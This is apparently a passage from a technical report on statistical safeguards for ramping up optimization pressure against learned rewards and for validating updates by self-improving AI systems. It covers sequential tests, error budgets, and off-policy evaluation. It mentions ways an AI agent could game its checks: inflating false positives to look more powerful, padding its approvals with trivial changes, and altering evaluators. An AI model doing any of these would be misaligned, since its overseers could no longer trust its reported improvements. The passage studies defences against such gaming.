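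The e-process is weaker partly because it reserves some of its permitted error for data that are never collected. Its false-positive rate was between 0.7% and 1.6% across the four schedules. Power also depended heavily on the size of the bet, λ. With 20 looks, power was 72.2% at the best λ of 0.31, but 58.9% at 0.50 and 11.9% at 0.10.

The disadvantage is greatest for small effects. With five looks, the e-process had 90% power to detect a true improvement from 30% to 50%, compared with 98% for the group sequential rule. For an improvement from 30% to 40%, the e-process had 26% power and the group sequential rule had 55%.

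Snyder and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing robot controllers. They ran an anytime-valid test alongside their own sequential test, which requires a preset maximum number of trials. When one controller succeeded at folding a towel 92% of the time and the other 56%, the two tests needed 20 and 21 trials per controller. On a simulated task with success rates of 56.4% and 40%, the anytime-valid test needed 192 trials and their own test needed 119. Each figure comes from a single sequence of trials, so the exact ratio could easily have been different.

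### Audits during a training run

If the developer has frozen the model and can commit to a maximum number of judgements, a spending function is better than an e-process even when audit dates are irregular, because it has more power, especially near the peak of true reward, where gains are small. An e-process is better when nobody can commit to a maximum, or when someone may want to extend an inconclusive audit. It also suits early looks at rare harms, where there may be too few cases for a normal approximation.

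Sokolova and Sokolov suggest combining the methods, using a group sequential boundary at planned looks and an e-process at unplanned ones. If either can trigger an advance, the permitted error has to be split between them. A developer could allot 0.02 to the boundary and 0.005 to the e-process, whose wealth would then have to reach 200. In the simulation with 20 planned looks, only 0.2% of trials crossed the e-process threshold without also crossing the group sequential boundary. Reserving error for an e-process is therefore worthwhile mainly if the audit may continue past its planned maximum.

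Successive audits during training examine different versions of the model, so a decision to advance needs evidence about the latest one. An e-process can still combine evidence across versions to raise an alarm. Suppose the developer compares each new version with the same saved model, and a gambler bets on the saved model with λ = 0.2. The null hypothesis is that no new version is worse than the saved model. Ville's inequality applies even though the model keeps changing, because each bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler under the null hypothesis.

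If the developer accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 10. When new versions start losing 60% of comparisons, the alarm takes about 114 decisive pairs to go off. It shows only that at least one version was worse, so the developer should then run a full audit of the latest version.

The alarm is much slower if training first improves the model. After 100 comparisons in which the new versions win 60% of the time, the gambler's wealth has typically fallen to about 0.002. If quality then drops and the new versions lose 60% of the time, the alarm takes about 417 more pairs. To shorten this delay, the developer can split the starting wealth into ten equal parts and begin betting with one part at each of the first ten audits. A part that starts when quality drops takes about 229 pairs to reach a wealth of 10 by itself.

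## Moving up an ordered series of pressure levels

A developer with five pressure levels may have to run five audits, each with its own chance of a false advance. Spending functions divide one error probability among several looks at the data, all testing the same hypothesis. Each new level brings a new hypothesis, so the use of spending functions for looks doesn't by itself justify dividing the error probability among levels in the same way.

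### Looks and levels

Interim looks test the same hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate. If n = 64 is no better than n = 16, that is true at every look. Moving to a new pressure level changes both the model and the hypothesis being tested.

Pooling data across levels would therefore be a serious mistake. Suppose judges compare 1,500 pairs at each step of the five-level example. The average change over all five steps is 0.19, so the pooled Z would be about 16.5. This is overwhelming evidence that the steps helped on average, even though the last one made the answers worse.

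Applying a spending function to unpooled audits does less damage but still allocates the allowed error poorly across levels. With five equally spaced levels and a total error probability of 0.025, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows less than one in a million at the first level and 0.0128 at the last. The test would be most lenient at the highest level, where harm is most likely.

An equal split of 0.005 per level is safe but stricter than necessary. The step from 16 to 64 would pass 84% of the time, compared with 95% at the full 0.025.

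### Fixed-sequence testing

Fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting the error rate α among the levels. The developer writes down the order of the levels and a null hypothesis for each, then tests the first level at the full α. If it passes, they test the next one, also at the full α. They stop testing at the first failure.

Using the full α every time looks too generous, but the proof that it works is short. Let k be the first level in the order whose null hypothesis is true, so the first one to which the developer should not advance. Nobody knows where k is, but its position is fixed. Advances to levels before k are correct. To make a false advance, at k or anywhere above it, the developer must pass the test at k, because failing there ends the series. Therefore

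P(at least one false advance) ≤ P(the test at k rejects its true null) ≤ α.

If no null hypothesis is true, no false advance is possible. The probability on the left is called the familywise error rate.

The proof doesn't require adding up errors from different levels, so it works for any number of levels. The audits don't have to be independent either. The developer can use the same prompts at every level if the models and comparisons were fixed in advance.

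The proof also assumes nothing about the shape of the true reward curve. It covers a smooth peak, a plateau, an abrupt drop or several peaks, because k is the first bad level. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a method that normally assumes more cautious settings never cause more loss. In synthetic tests where this assumption failed, the standard method exceeded its risk limit, but a version that started from the safe end and stopped before the first violation stayed within the limit. Its guarantee differs because it limits average loss and requires the procedure to be stable when one data point changes.

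The shape does affect power, because one step with little or no gain prevents the procedure from reaching any higher level. Extra levels can also reduce power by splitting one gain into smaller ones. With 1,500 pairs per audit, adding a level at n = 32 would cut the chance of reaching n = 64 from 95% to 15%.

### The five-level ramp

The next table applies fixed-sequence testing to the five-level example. Each audit tests the null hypothesis that the new level is no better than the previous one, using 1,500 fresh pairs and a one-sided α of 0.025. The paired differences again have a standard deviation of 1, and the figures are calculated from the illustrative curve.

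| Level tested (n) | True change from the level before | Chance of passing, if tested | Chance that the ramp ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.639 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 16 | +0.257 | almost 100% | 5.4% |
| 64 | +0.092 | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| 256 | +0.0075 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | −0.043 | 0.01% | 0.0006% |

The ramp ends at n = 64 in about 90% of runs, where true reward is only 0.0075 lower than at n = 256. When it stops at n = 16, true reward is 0.100 lower. This happens in only 5.4% of runs but accounts for about 44% of the average shortfall of 0.012.

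A false advance happens in about six runs per million, far below the permitted 2.5%, partly because the small gain at n = 256 usually stops the ramp before it reaches the harmful level. If the plateau started at n = 64, the rate would be close to 2.5%, and with independent audits the developer would wrongly climb two or more levels in about one run in 1,600.

### Looks within a level

The average ramp uses about 6,000 pairs, and interim looks can reduce this. Each level gets its own spending function, which starts from zero and can spend the full α. Bartroff and Song (2013) prove in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* that this controls the familywise error rate. The argument is the same as before, except that a false advance now requires the test at k to cross its boundary at some look, and the spending function limits the probability of such a crossing to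 α. An e-process also works if it restarts at each level and must reach 40 before the ramp advances.

With four equally spaced looks per level and O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, the ramp still ends at n = 64 about 90% of the time but uses only about 3,400 pairs on average. Most of the saving comes from the first two steps, where the gains are large. A futility boundary would save additional pairs at n = 256.

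Bartroff and Song found a similar saving in data on chromosome damage from tuberculosis drugs. Their analysis had six hypotheses in four ordered groups and used measurements from 31 patients and their matched controls. With five looks at the data, the test needed 18.9 patients on average to reach all its decisions, the same as when the data were checked after each patient. Even two looks reduced the average to 21.3.

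A developer who audits several levels at once has to be more careful. Suppose each batch of judgements covers every step, and the lower step passes at the first look. If the developer then tests the next step at the usual threshold of 1.96, at that look and the three that follow, they will falsely advance about 6% of the time when the step brings no gain. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) therefore calls for a separate error-control strategy for each endpoint in a trial.

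The next step might also cross its own boundary before the lower one has passed, then fall back below it. In *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures*, Kluge and Brannath (2026) describe two valid ways to handle this. One counts the earlier crossing, and the other uses only the current result. The second suits a learned reward better because it doesn't rely on evidence that later judgements have weakened.

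Fixed-sequence testing is less informative about the size of each gain. Kluge and Brannath explain that the matching confidence intervals have lower limits of zero for the steps that passed, unless every step passes. After a ramp that ends at n = 64, the developer could therefore claim only that each of the three steps helped, although the first gained 0.639. Kluge and Brannath offer more informative intervals with a small loss of power.

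### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses these methods to choose settings for a trained model. The user lists candidate settings, such as confidence thresholds, and sets a maximum acceptable risk. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that its risk exceeds that maximum. The user tests the candidates on held-out data with fixed-sequence testing or another method that controls the familywise error rate.

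The result is a set of approved settings that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all meet the limit. The user can therefore pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

The n in best-of-n is a setting that can be changed without changing the model. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, give a language model's sampling temperature as another example. Learn then Test applies directly to a harm ceiling, since both use a fixed limit. The ramp compares each level with the previous one instead of with a fixed limit, but the proof is the same.

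In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted two settings of an image classifier. One controlled when it flagged an image as unlike its training data, and the other controlled how many possible labels it listed. The classifier was allowed to wrongly flag at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave out the correct label at most 1% of the time. There were about a million combinations of settings, so splitting the permitted 10% chance of error equally would have left one in ten million for each.

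The team instead used a graphical method that passes the error allowance of approved settings to their neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen settings broke a limit 10% of the time, exactly the rate permitted, so the method was barely stricter than necessary. The classifier also flagged over 99% of images from a different dataset. Each split left only 2,000 images for checking the result, so some of the apparent violations may have been noise.

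*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) replaces the fixed-size tests with e-processes. For each candidate, a separate gambler bets that the candidate meets the requirement. After every round, the user can stop or choose which candidate to test next.

Their main experiment is close to the problem of optimization pressure. They trained 20 controllers for a simulated running robot, varying the strength of a penalty that kept each controller close to recorded behaviour. A controller counted as reliable if its average reward was above 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a familywise error rate of 10% and 5,000 test runs, the share of reliable controllers they found rose from 32% to 85% as the choice of what to test depended more on earlier results.

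Both methods in the comparison used e-processes, so the gain came from choosing what to test and is not evidence that e-processes have more power than ordinary tests with a fixed sample size. Zecchin and colleagues wanted to find as many reliable settings as possible, which is not the aim of a ramp. Their method can test the most aggressive candidate at any time, which is fine for saved answers but risky if testing exposes users to the model.

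### What breaks the guarantee

Each retry of a failed level adds another chance of approving it by mistake. If the level brings no gain and each audit is independent with a significance threshold of 0.025, the chance that at least one audit passes is 4.9% with two audits and 22% with ten.

Continuing past a failed level has a similar effect, because the developer may then test several true nulls. If all five levels are equally good and no better than the base policy, testing all of them produces at least one false advance 11.9% of the time. *Clinical research and methodology* (2024) describes the strict rule in medical trials that researchers can draw no conclusions from any test after the first inconclusive one, even if its p-value is below 0.05.

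Skipping also makes the comparison between adjacent levels misleading. Suppose true reward is 0.9 at n = 16, 0.7 at n = 64 and 0.8 at n = 256. The developer correctly rejects n = 64, then correctly finds that n = 256 is better than n = 64, but moving from 16 to 256 would still make the answers worse.

A developer who audits all five levels and then puts the most impressive result first is in effect testing every level, and would also err 11.9% of the time on the same plateau. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that any order is valid if the user chooses it without looking at the test data. When no order is obvious, they use part of the data to choose one and the rest for testing.

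The developer can still adjust the plan between levels if each audit uses fresh prompts. After approving n = 16, they might test 64 or 256 next, comparing it with n = 16. Whichever they choose, the first true null they test passes with probability at most α, and a failure still ends the series.

Reusing prompts removes this freedom, because earlier results carry information about the next test. Feng and colleagues handle reuse by counting every hypothesis that could arise from each possible history of approvals and refusals. Five updates produce 31 hypotheses, and the permitted error must be divided among them.

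### Allowing for a failure

A developer who wants a second attempt can plan for it by giving each level one audit at 0.020 and, if that fails, another on fresh prompts at 0.005. The first true null then has at most a 0.025 chance of passing in total, so the guarantee still holds. In the example, the step from 16 to 64 now passes 99.0% of the time instead of 94.6%. The developer usually has to run an extra audit at n = 256, because the first attempt there nearly always fails.

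The fallback procedure, which *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) attributes to Wiens, lets testing continue after a failure. Each of the five levels starts with an error allowance of 0.005. When a level passes, the allowance used to test it is added to the next level's 0.005. When a level fails, its allowance is lost, but the next level still has its own 0.005.

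To avoid the misleading comparison with a rejected level, the developer should compare each new level with the highest one approved so far, using fresh prompts. The guarantee then holds because, before the first false advance, every test of a true null has failed to reject it and lost its allowance, so the allowances spent on true nulls can't add up to more than 0.025.

In the five-level example, n = 64 gets an allowance of 0.015 and passes 91.9% of the time, slightly less often than under fixed-sequence testing. If n = 64 fails, the developer compares n = 256 with n = 16. The true gain is 0.100, so this test passes 90% of the time even with an allowance of only 0.005. The average shortfall drops from 0.012 to 0.007, but the developer now audits all five levels, which takes 7,500 pairs instead of about 6,000.

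Both procedures are special cases of the graphical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues used. Each hypothesis is a point in a diagram and starts with a share of α, and arrows show where its share goes if it passes. Fixed-sequence testing gives all of α to the first level and moves all of it to the next level after each pass. The fallback procedure uses the same arrows but divides α among the levels at the start.

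A developer with two learned rewards could use a different diagram, in which each reward has its own ramp with a starting allowance of 0.0125, and a ramp that passes every level transfers its allowance to the other. The total error stays at α as long as the starting allowances add up to α, no point in the diagram transfers more than it has, and the developer fixes the diagram before seeing any results. The method requires a finite list of hypotheses, so it can't cover an open-ended series of updates with retrained rewards.

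## Controlling errors over an unlimited series of updates

A developer can retrain the reward model on new comparisons, optimize against it, audit the result and repeat this indefinitely. Fixed-sequence testing would also limit false advances in this series, but the series would have to end at the first failed audit. After a failure, developers usually want to gather more data and propose a different update, so they need an error limit that still holds if they continue.

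Testing every update at the same error rate doesn't provide one. Suppose a developer proposes G bad updates, and each passes its audit with probability η, independently of the others. Each fails with probability 1 − η, so all of them fail with probability (1 − η)^G. The probability that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − η)^G,

which approaches 1 as G grows. With η at 0.025, it reaches 51% after 28 bad proposals and 92% after 100.

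### Budgets with a finite sum

The remedy is to lower the permitted error from one test to the next, so that the total stays finite however many tests there are. Let δ be the permitted probability of ever adopting a bad update. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, multiply δ by any sequence of nonnegative numbers that sums to 1, and give each test its share. Two common choices for test k are

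α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)] and α_k = 6δ/(π²k²).

The shares in the first formula add up to δ because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so every term in the sum cancels except the initial 1. The second formula uses Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

The proof that this works takes one line. Let B_k be the event that update k is bad and the developer adopts it. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, B_k has probability at most α_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

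P(B₁ or B₂ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … = δ.

The events don't have to be independent. The developer can use all earlier results to design the next update, but must freeze it and fix α_k before seeing any new judgements. The index k must count every audit, including failed and abandoned ones.

In a betting test, the gambler's wealth must reach 1/α_k. With δ = 0.05 and the k(k + 1) formula, this threshold is 40 at the first test and 202,000 at the hundredth. Because wealth grows by multiplication, the number of pairs depends on log(1/α_k), which rises only from 3.7 to 12.2. If judges prefer the new model 65% of the time and the gambler makes the best bet, the audit typically needs 81 decisive pairs at the first test and 267 at the hundredth.

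Fixed-size audits behave similarly. The next table assumes a true gain of 0.092, as in the step from n = 16 to n = 64 in the five-level example. Its pair counts and powers come from the earlier normal approximation, not from a published audit.

| Test number k | α_k | log(1/α_k) | Pairs needed for a power of 0.9 | Power if the audit stays at 1,240 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.7 | 1,240 | 90% |
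| 2 | 0.0083 | 4.8 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 7.7 | 2,500 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 12.2 | 3,840 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 16.8 | 5,160 | 2% |

The thousandth test needs about four times as many pairs as the first. Halving the true gain also roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, so shrinking gains will probably be a bigger obstacle than the shrinking error budget. But a developer who never enlarges the audits will eventually approve almost nothing.

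If the developer can commit to a maximum number of updates, dividing δ equally among them may be better. With 20 updates and δ = 0.05, each test gets 0.0025, which is more than the k(k + 1) formula gives from the fifth test on.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

The published systems described below decide whether to keep a change to a model or agent based on a measured score, such as accuracy. None controls how hard a learned reward is optimized. We infer that their rules could be used for that purpose, with an audit of true reward as the score.

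In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues (October 2025, revised 2026) requires a statistical test instead.

The system proposes a change, which it may screen on development data, and then freezes the candidate, the current model and the scoring rule. Before collecting new evidence, it records α_k as spent. It then scores both versions on the same fresh examples and adopts the candidate only if the test passes. Restarting the system doesn't reset the count, and the system can't modify the evaluator or the record of its budget. If each test is valid and the scoring rule and the distribution of examples stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ every adopted change is an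 improvement, though the system may never adopt one.

In the main experiment, the system adjusted a numerical integration program. The score was the share of 36 problems the program solved to within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each and counted a run as having a false commitment if it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a false commitment | Final share of problems solved | Scored pairs per run |
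|---|---|---|---|
| Better on 8 screening examples | 76.50% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 0.05 every time | 0.00% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test at 0.05/[k(k + 1)] | 0.00% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The experiment is good evidence for confirming a change on fresh examples, but shrinking the error budget did no better than testing at 0.05 every time. With a stricter tolerance, even screening alone made no false commitments and reached the same final score as the other two rules.

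The two kinds of test did differ in simulations with artificial proposals, 30% of which had no effect. Across four settings, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs had a false commitment when each test used an error level of 0.05, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shrinking budget. The first range is low for 40 rounds because screening removed most of the useless proposals. A typical run tested fewer than four of them, and a calculation from the stated settings gives each only about a 1% chance of passing. At the same rates, about a third of runs would have a false commitment over 400 rounds.

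The shrinking budget lowered the error rate but also kept fewer good updates. When the larger gains on offer were 0.25, it kept 5.03 good updates per run instead of 5.36. When they were 0.10, it kept only 0.32 instead of 1.30, a loss of about three quarters. Nearly all the false commitments it prevented were to changes with no effect, which do little damage.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired draws per test. The first candidate raised accuracy by 11.9 points and passed at a level of 0.025. The second, trained from the first, scored 0.4 points higher on the development images but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept the first. Testing at 0.05 each time would have given the same decisions.

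### When the budget runs low

Feng and colleagues, in their 2019 work on medical software, discuss "alpha-death", the loss of power that occurs when a procedure keeps using up its error budget without regaining any. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for audits that each collect at most N wins or losses. Any particular sequence of N results is at most 2^N times as probable for a good update as for a useless one, so a good update passes with probability at most 2^N × α_k. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the system will adopt only finitely many updates, even if it runs forever. For N = 512, the bound is far too large to predict when adoptions will stop. The result doesn't apply if audits keep growing.

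A developer can also recycle the error allowance from successful tests. Tian and Ramdas extend the fallback procedure to endless series, so that when an update passes, its allowance carries over to the next one. With δ = 0.05 and the k(k + 1) formula, the fourth test gets 0.0025 without recycling, or 0.04 if the first three updates all pass and their allowances are recycled.

In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, recycling made almost no difference when real effects were scattered through the series, because most of the recycled allowance went to useless hypotheses. It helped when real effects were clustered at the start. Successive updates to a learned reward may well follow that pattern, since Wolf and colleagues found that most methods gained little after three rounds.

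Another of their methods, ADDIS-Spending, lowers the significance level for the next test only when the current p-value is ambiguous, meaning neither very small nor very large. In exchange, every level shrinks by a constant factor. If the developer counts p-values between 0.25 and 0.75 as ambiguous, every level is halved. If 10 of the first 99 tests were ambiguous, the hundredth test then gets a level of 0.00019, which is 38 times its level under the plain rule.

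This method requires tests that are independent, or dependent only on nearby tests. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) adapts it to trials with interim looks, where one test may start before another has finished. Unfinished tests count as ambiguous until they reach a decision. Yao and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail when several treatments share one control group. Audits that compare several updates with the same saved answers would have the same problem.

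Recycling makes a large difference when the developer has to reuse test data. In a 2022 simulation by Feng and colleagues, a developer proposed up to 15 updates to a prediction model and tested them all on the same 800 cases. The possible histories of approvals and refusals over 15 updates produce 32,767 hypotheses. Splitting a 10% error allowance equally among them left about three in a million for each, and the developer got only two updates approved on average. Passing the error allowance of approved updates on to later tests raised this average to 4.5. Methods that also used the similarity between successive models reached 5 and 5.5.

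In a separate simulation where every proposal was worse than the original, testing each of 50 updates at a 10% error level approved at least one bad update 75% of the time. The recycling methods stayed within the 10% limit, but they need a maximum number of updates, so they don't work for an endless series.

The 2019 procedure avoids alpha-death by limiting errors only within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test's share of that limit becomes available again when the test leaves the window, so the developer can keep testing at a significance level of about 0.013 forever. But the expected number of bad approvals allowed in total grows with the number of rounds, reaching two after 150, so the procedure can't provide a lifetime guarantee.

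### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies a lifetime budget to two AI agents that analyse data. One agent decides whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product, and the other whether an online shop should launch a new feature. Each should make a false positive decision at most 5% of the time, even as developers or the agent itself keep changing its methods.

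Before each change takes effect, a validator freezes the new version and runs it on newly simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. These cover many scenarios, with different sample sizes and dropout rates, for example. The validator computes an upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate in each scenario and approves the version only if every limit is at most 4.52%. For update r, it allows itself an error probability of

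6(δ − δ₀)/(π²r²),

where δ is 0.005 and δ₀ = 0.001 covers possible errors in the standard analysis that serves as a reference. The threshold is below 5% to leave room for mistakes by the validator. Even if a wrongly approved version always gave false positives, the overall rate would be at most 0.0452 + 0.005 × (1 − 0.0452) = 0.05.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change per round for ten rounds, and the team repeated this 20 times for each deployment rule. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 0.098 for the drug agent and 0.183 for the product agent. With continual validation, they never exceeded 0.045 for the drug agent and 0.044 for the product agent. The validated agents kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the power of an ideal rule that adopted only valid changes that increased power.

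A rule that tested only whether power had improved did much worse, because an agent can detect more real effects simply by declaring an effect more often. The false-positive rate under this rule reached 0.817 for the product agent.

In one run, the model proposed checking the product data every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 0.17. The validator rejected this, and the model then devised a rule, similar to an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, that allowed early launches only for very small p-values and adjusted the final threshold.

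The experiments don't isolate the benefit of the shrinking budget. They lasted only ten rounds, and none of the alternatives ran fresh simulations at a constant confidence level. The guarantee also covers only the simulated scenarios. In other scenarios, the drug agent's false-positive rate occasionally exceeded 5%, reaching at most 5.8%.

Simulation also makes the method practical. Sun and colleagues derive how many datasets are enough for a good version to pass. If there are 40 scenarios and the version's true false-positive rate is one percentage point below the threshold, about 24,000 datasets per scenario give it a 95% chance of passing at the first update. The hundredth update needs about 58,000 per scenario for the same chance. A computer can generate these, but nobody can simulate how people will judge the answers of a newly optimized language model, and collecting that many human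 judgements for every update would be extremely expensive.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

Another approach tolerates some bad updates as long as they remain a small share of those adopted. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. Their procedure, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

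(adopted updates that lose at least ε) / (all adopted updates),

where ε is a noninferiority margin and the ratio counts as zero if the agent adopts nothing.

TRUST starts with a balance q, the highest permitted rate. Let B be the remaining balance, R the number of updates adopted so far and ρ the fraction of the balance to spend in this round. The next test has

level = ρB(R + 1), up to a fixed cap, and cost = level/(R + 1).

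The remaining error budget never increases, but after each adoption the same amount of budget allows a higher test level. With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, an equal split uses 0.01 per round, which gives a test level of 0.01 before any adoptions and 0.05 after four. A language model can raise or lower ρ for each proposal, and the guarantee holds even if its adjustments are poor, because TRUST fixes ρ before testing.

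Suppose the agent tests a bad update after R earlier adoptions. If it adopts the update, the final number of adoptions is at least R + 1, so the update adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad adoptions. The agent adopts it with probability at most equal to the test's level, so its expected contribution is at most that level divided by R + 1. These bounds sum to at most q over all tests, so the expected final share is also at most q.

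Gao, Qi and Cui tested TRUST with two language models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, with five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. A greedy rule kept any update that scored higher on the validation examples, and on average 45.59% of the updates it adopted brought no improvement. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%. The reported standard errors imply that all of TRUST's unhelpful updates came from two of the 30 runs, one in which half the adopted updates failed to help and another in which a third did. Scores on separate test questions rose by an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy rule. With PACE, which limits errors in each round separately, only 1.1% of adopted updates brought no improvement, but scores rose by less, 22.4 points.

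One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted no changes in any run, and another adopted only three in total, partly because the validation sets were small. With a total error budget of 0.05 and tests on all 200 examples, the version that uses Hoeffding's inequality would need an observed gain of 19 points to adopt a change at the first test and 31 points at the thirtieth.

The comparison also favours TRUST because its updates had to meet a looser standard. The Gödel machine had to show that each update was an improvement, while TRUST had to show only that an update lost less than 10 points, and up to 30% of its adopted updates could violate even that limit. TRUST's observed results were far better than its guarantee, which also depends on an assumption about how much reusing validation examples inflates scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between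 the systems comes from limiting the share of adopted updates that are errors instead of the probability of making any error.

### When one bad update is too many

If every proposal is bad, limiting the expected share of bad updates among those adopted is as strict as limiting the probability of adopting any bad update. A single adoption makes the share 100%, so the expected share equals the probability of adopting anything. Limiting the share becomes more lenient only as good updates accumulate. A developer who adopts 100 updates with an expected bad share of 5% should expect about five bad ones.

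That may be acceptable if each bad update slightly lowers quality and the developer can restore the previous model. It is unsuitable if one bad update could do permanent damage, for example by giving users dangerous instructions or leaking private data. The ratio doesn't reflect how serious each error is, and ninety-five improvements in writing style don't make up for that kind of damage. Even a reversible update can have lasting effects. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a saved model doesn't recover the resources spent since or the opportunities missed.

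Developers can also make the share of bad approvals look better by adding easy successes. Feng and colleagues noted in 2019 that a developer could collect approvals indefinitely by alternating between two equally good models. They therefore divided bad approvals by the number of new benchmarks, each of which must be better than the last. TRUST counts every adoption, including those that bring no gain, so nine adoptions of trivial changes would multiply the permitted error for the next serious proposal by ten, up to the cap.

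Drug regulation generally requires the stricter standard. Yao and colleagues describe control of the familywise error rate as the usual requirement for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. They cite Cui and colleagues, who argue that limiting the share of false findings does not comply with current regulatory policy.

A developer can use both standards at once, applying the stricter one only to the errors that are hardest to undo. For example, the harm ceiling could have a lifetime error budget of 0.01, while the improvement test limits the expected share of useless updates to 10%. Both guarantees hold if the developer adopts an update only when it passes both tests.

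### A ramp within each update

Each update in a series of learned rewards may include its own ramp of optimization levels. For update k, the developer runs fixed-sequence testing with α_k at every level. The probability of a false advance anywhere in that ramp is at most α_k, so the probability of at least one false advance across all ramps is at most δ. The developer can also take interim looks by using a spending function that totals α_k at each level.

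With δ = 0.05, the third update has α₃ = 0.0042. If its true rewards match the five-level example, the step from 16 to 64 would pass an audit of 1,500 pairs about 82% of the time, compared with 95% when α is 0.025. By the tenth update, the pass rate falls to 60% unless the audits include more pairs.

Training a new reward model doesn't restore the error budget, because the developer is still making decisions about true reward and each new ramp is another chance to get one wrong. The developer can restart the count only by accepting another δ of risk.

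The developer also has to measure quality the same way throughout the series. If the judges, instructions or mix of prompts change, beating the previous model doesn't show that quality has risen since the start. One model could gain on coding questions and lose on medical ones, and the next could do the reverse. Comparing each new model with every earlier approved one, as for bio-creep, would reveal this.

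## Judging the next level before trying it

An audit at one level of optimization pressure covers only that level. To audit the next level, the developer has to run the system at that level before knowing whether it is safe. This matters little for a chatbot, because judges can read saved answers that no user ever sees. It matters more for an agent that sends emails, spends money or controls laboratory equipment, because running it for an audit already means using it. A reinforcement-learning run also takes a lot of computing time before there is anything to audit.

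Some methods predict the next level's behaviour from evidence gathered at lower levels. A few work before anyone has trained the next policy.

### Reweighting old evidence

Suppose 10% of the current policy's answers are long and 90% are short, while the next policy would give 30% long answers and 70% short ones. To predict the next policy's average true reward without seeing its answers, the developer can count each audited long answer three times and each short one 0.78 times. If long answers have an average true reward of 0.2 and short ones 0.5, the prediction is 0.41, down from 0.47 for the current policy. But an audit of 100 answers contains only about ten long ones, and those ten carry 30% of the weight in the prediction.

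This is importance weighting. For any quantity f that depends on the answer y to a prompt x,

average of f under π_next = average of [π_next(y|x) / π_now(y|x)] × f(y) under π_now.

A language model can compute the probability of any given text, so the developer only needs to feed the saved answers to both models. The next policy must already exist, but it doesn't have to generate any answers.

For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and it can become very large. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates this with a simulated car that has to climb a hill in at most 20 steps. Each attempt earns a return between 0 and 1. After weighting, a single return could reach about 2.5 billion, although among 100,000 attempts the largest was 316 and the average was 0.191. A standard confidence bound that allows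 for the largest possible value gave a lower limit of −5,831,000 for the new policy's performance, which is useless because performance is already known to lie between 0 and 1.

The team solved this by clipping every weighted return at a threshold. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower confidence limit for the clipped average is also valid for the unclipped one. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold, about 100, and the rest to compute a 95% lower limit of 0.154.

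A second test used a simulator of an online advertising system, built from a large company's website data. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the proposed one 0.086. With data from 2 million users of the existing policy, the lower limit for the proposed one was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. If clicks follow a Poisson distribution, a direct trial of the new policy would need only about 8,000 users to detect the improvement with 90% power. Part of this gap arises because the lower limit doesn't assume normality, but data from one policy are also usually a poor guide to another. The method makes sense when old data are plentiful and a bad trial would do a lot of harm.

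Clipping lowers estimates of both reward and harm. This is safe for rewards, but it makes the next level look less harmful than it is. The harm estimate also leaves out harmful answers that the current policy never gives. The developer can avoid both problems by scoring harmless answers as 1 and harmful ones as 0, and estimating the harmless share. Any weight lost to clipping or missing answers then counts as harm, so if the lower limit on the harmless share is 97%, harm is at most 3%.

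*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, uses such confidence limits to propose new policies repeatedly. The user sets a performance floor and the acceptable probability of a policy falling below it. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) replaces limits for a fixed sample size with confidence sequences, which allow the user to stop at any time.

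### How far apart to place the levels

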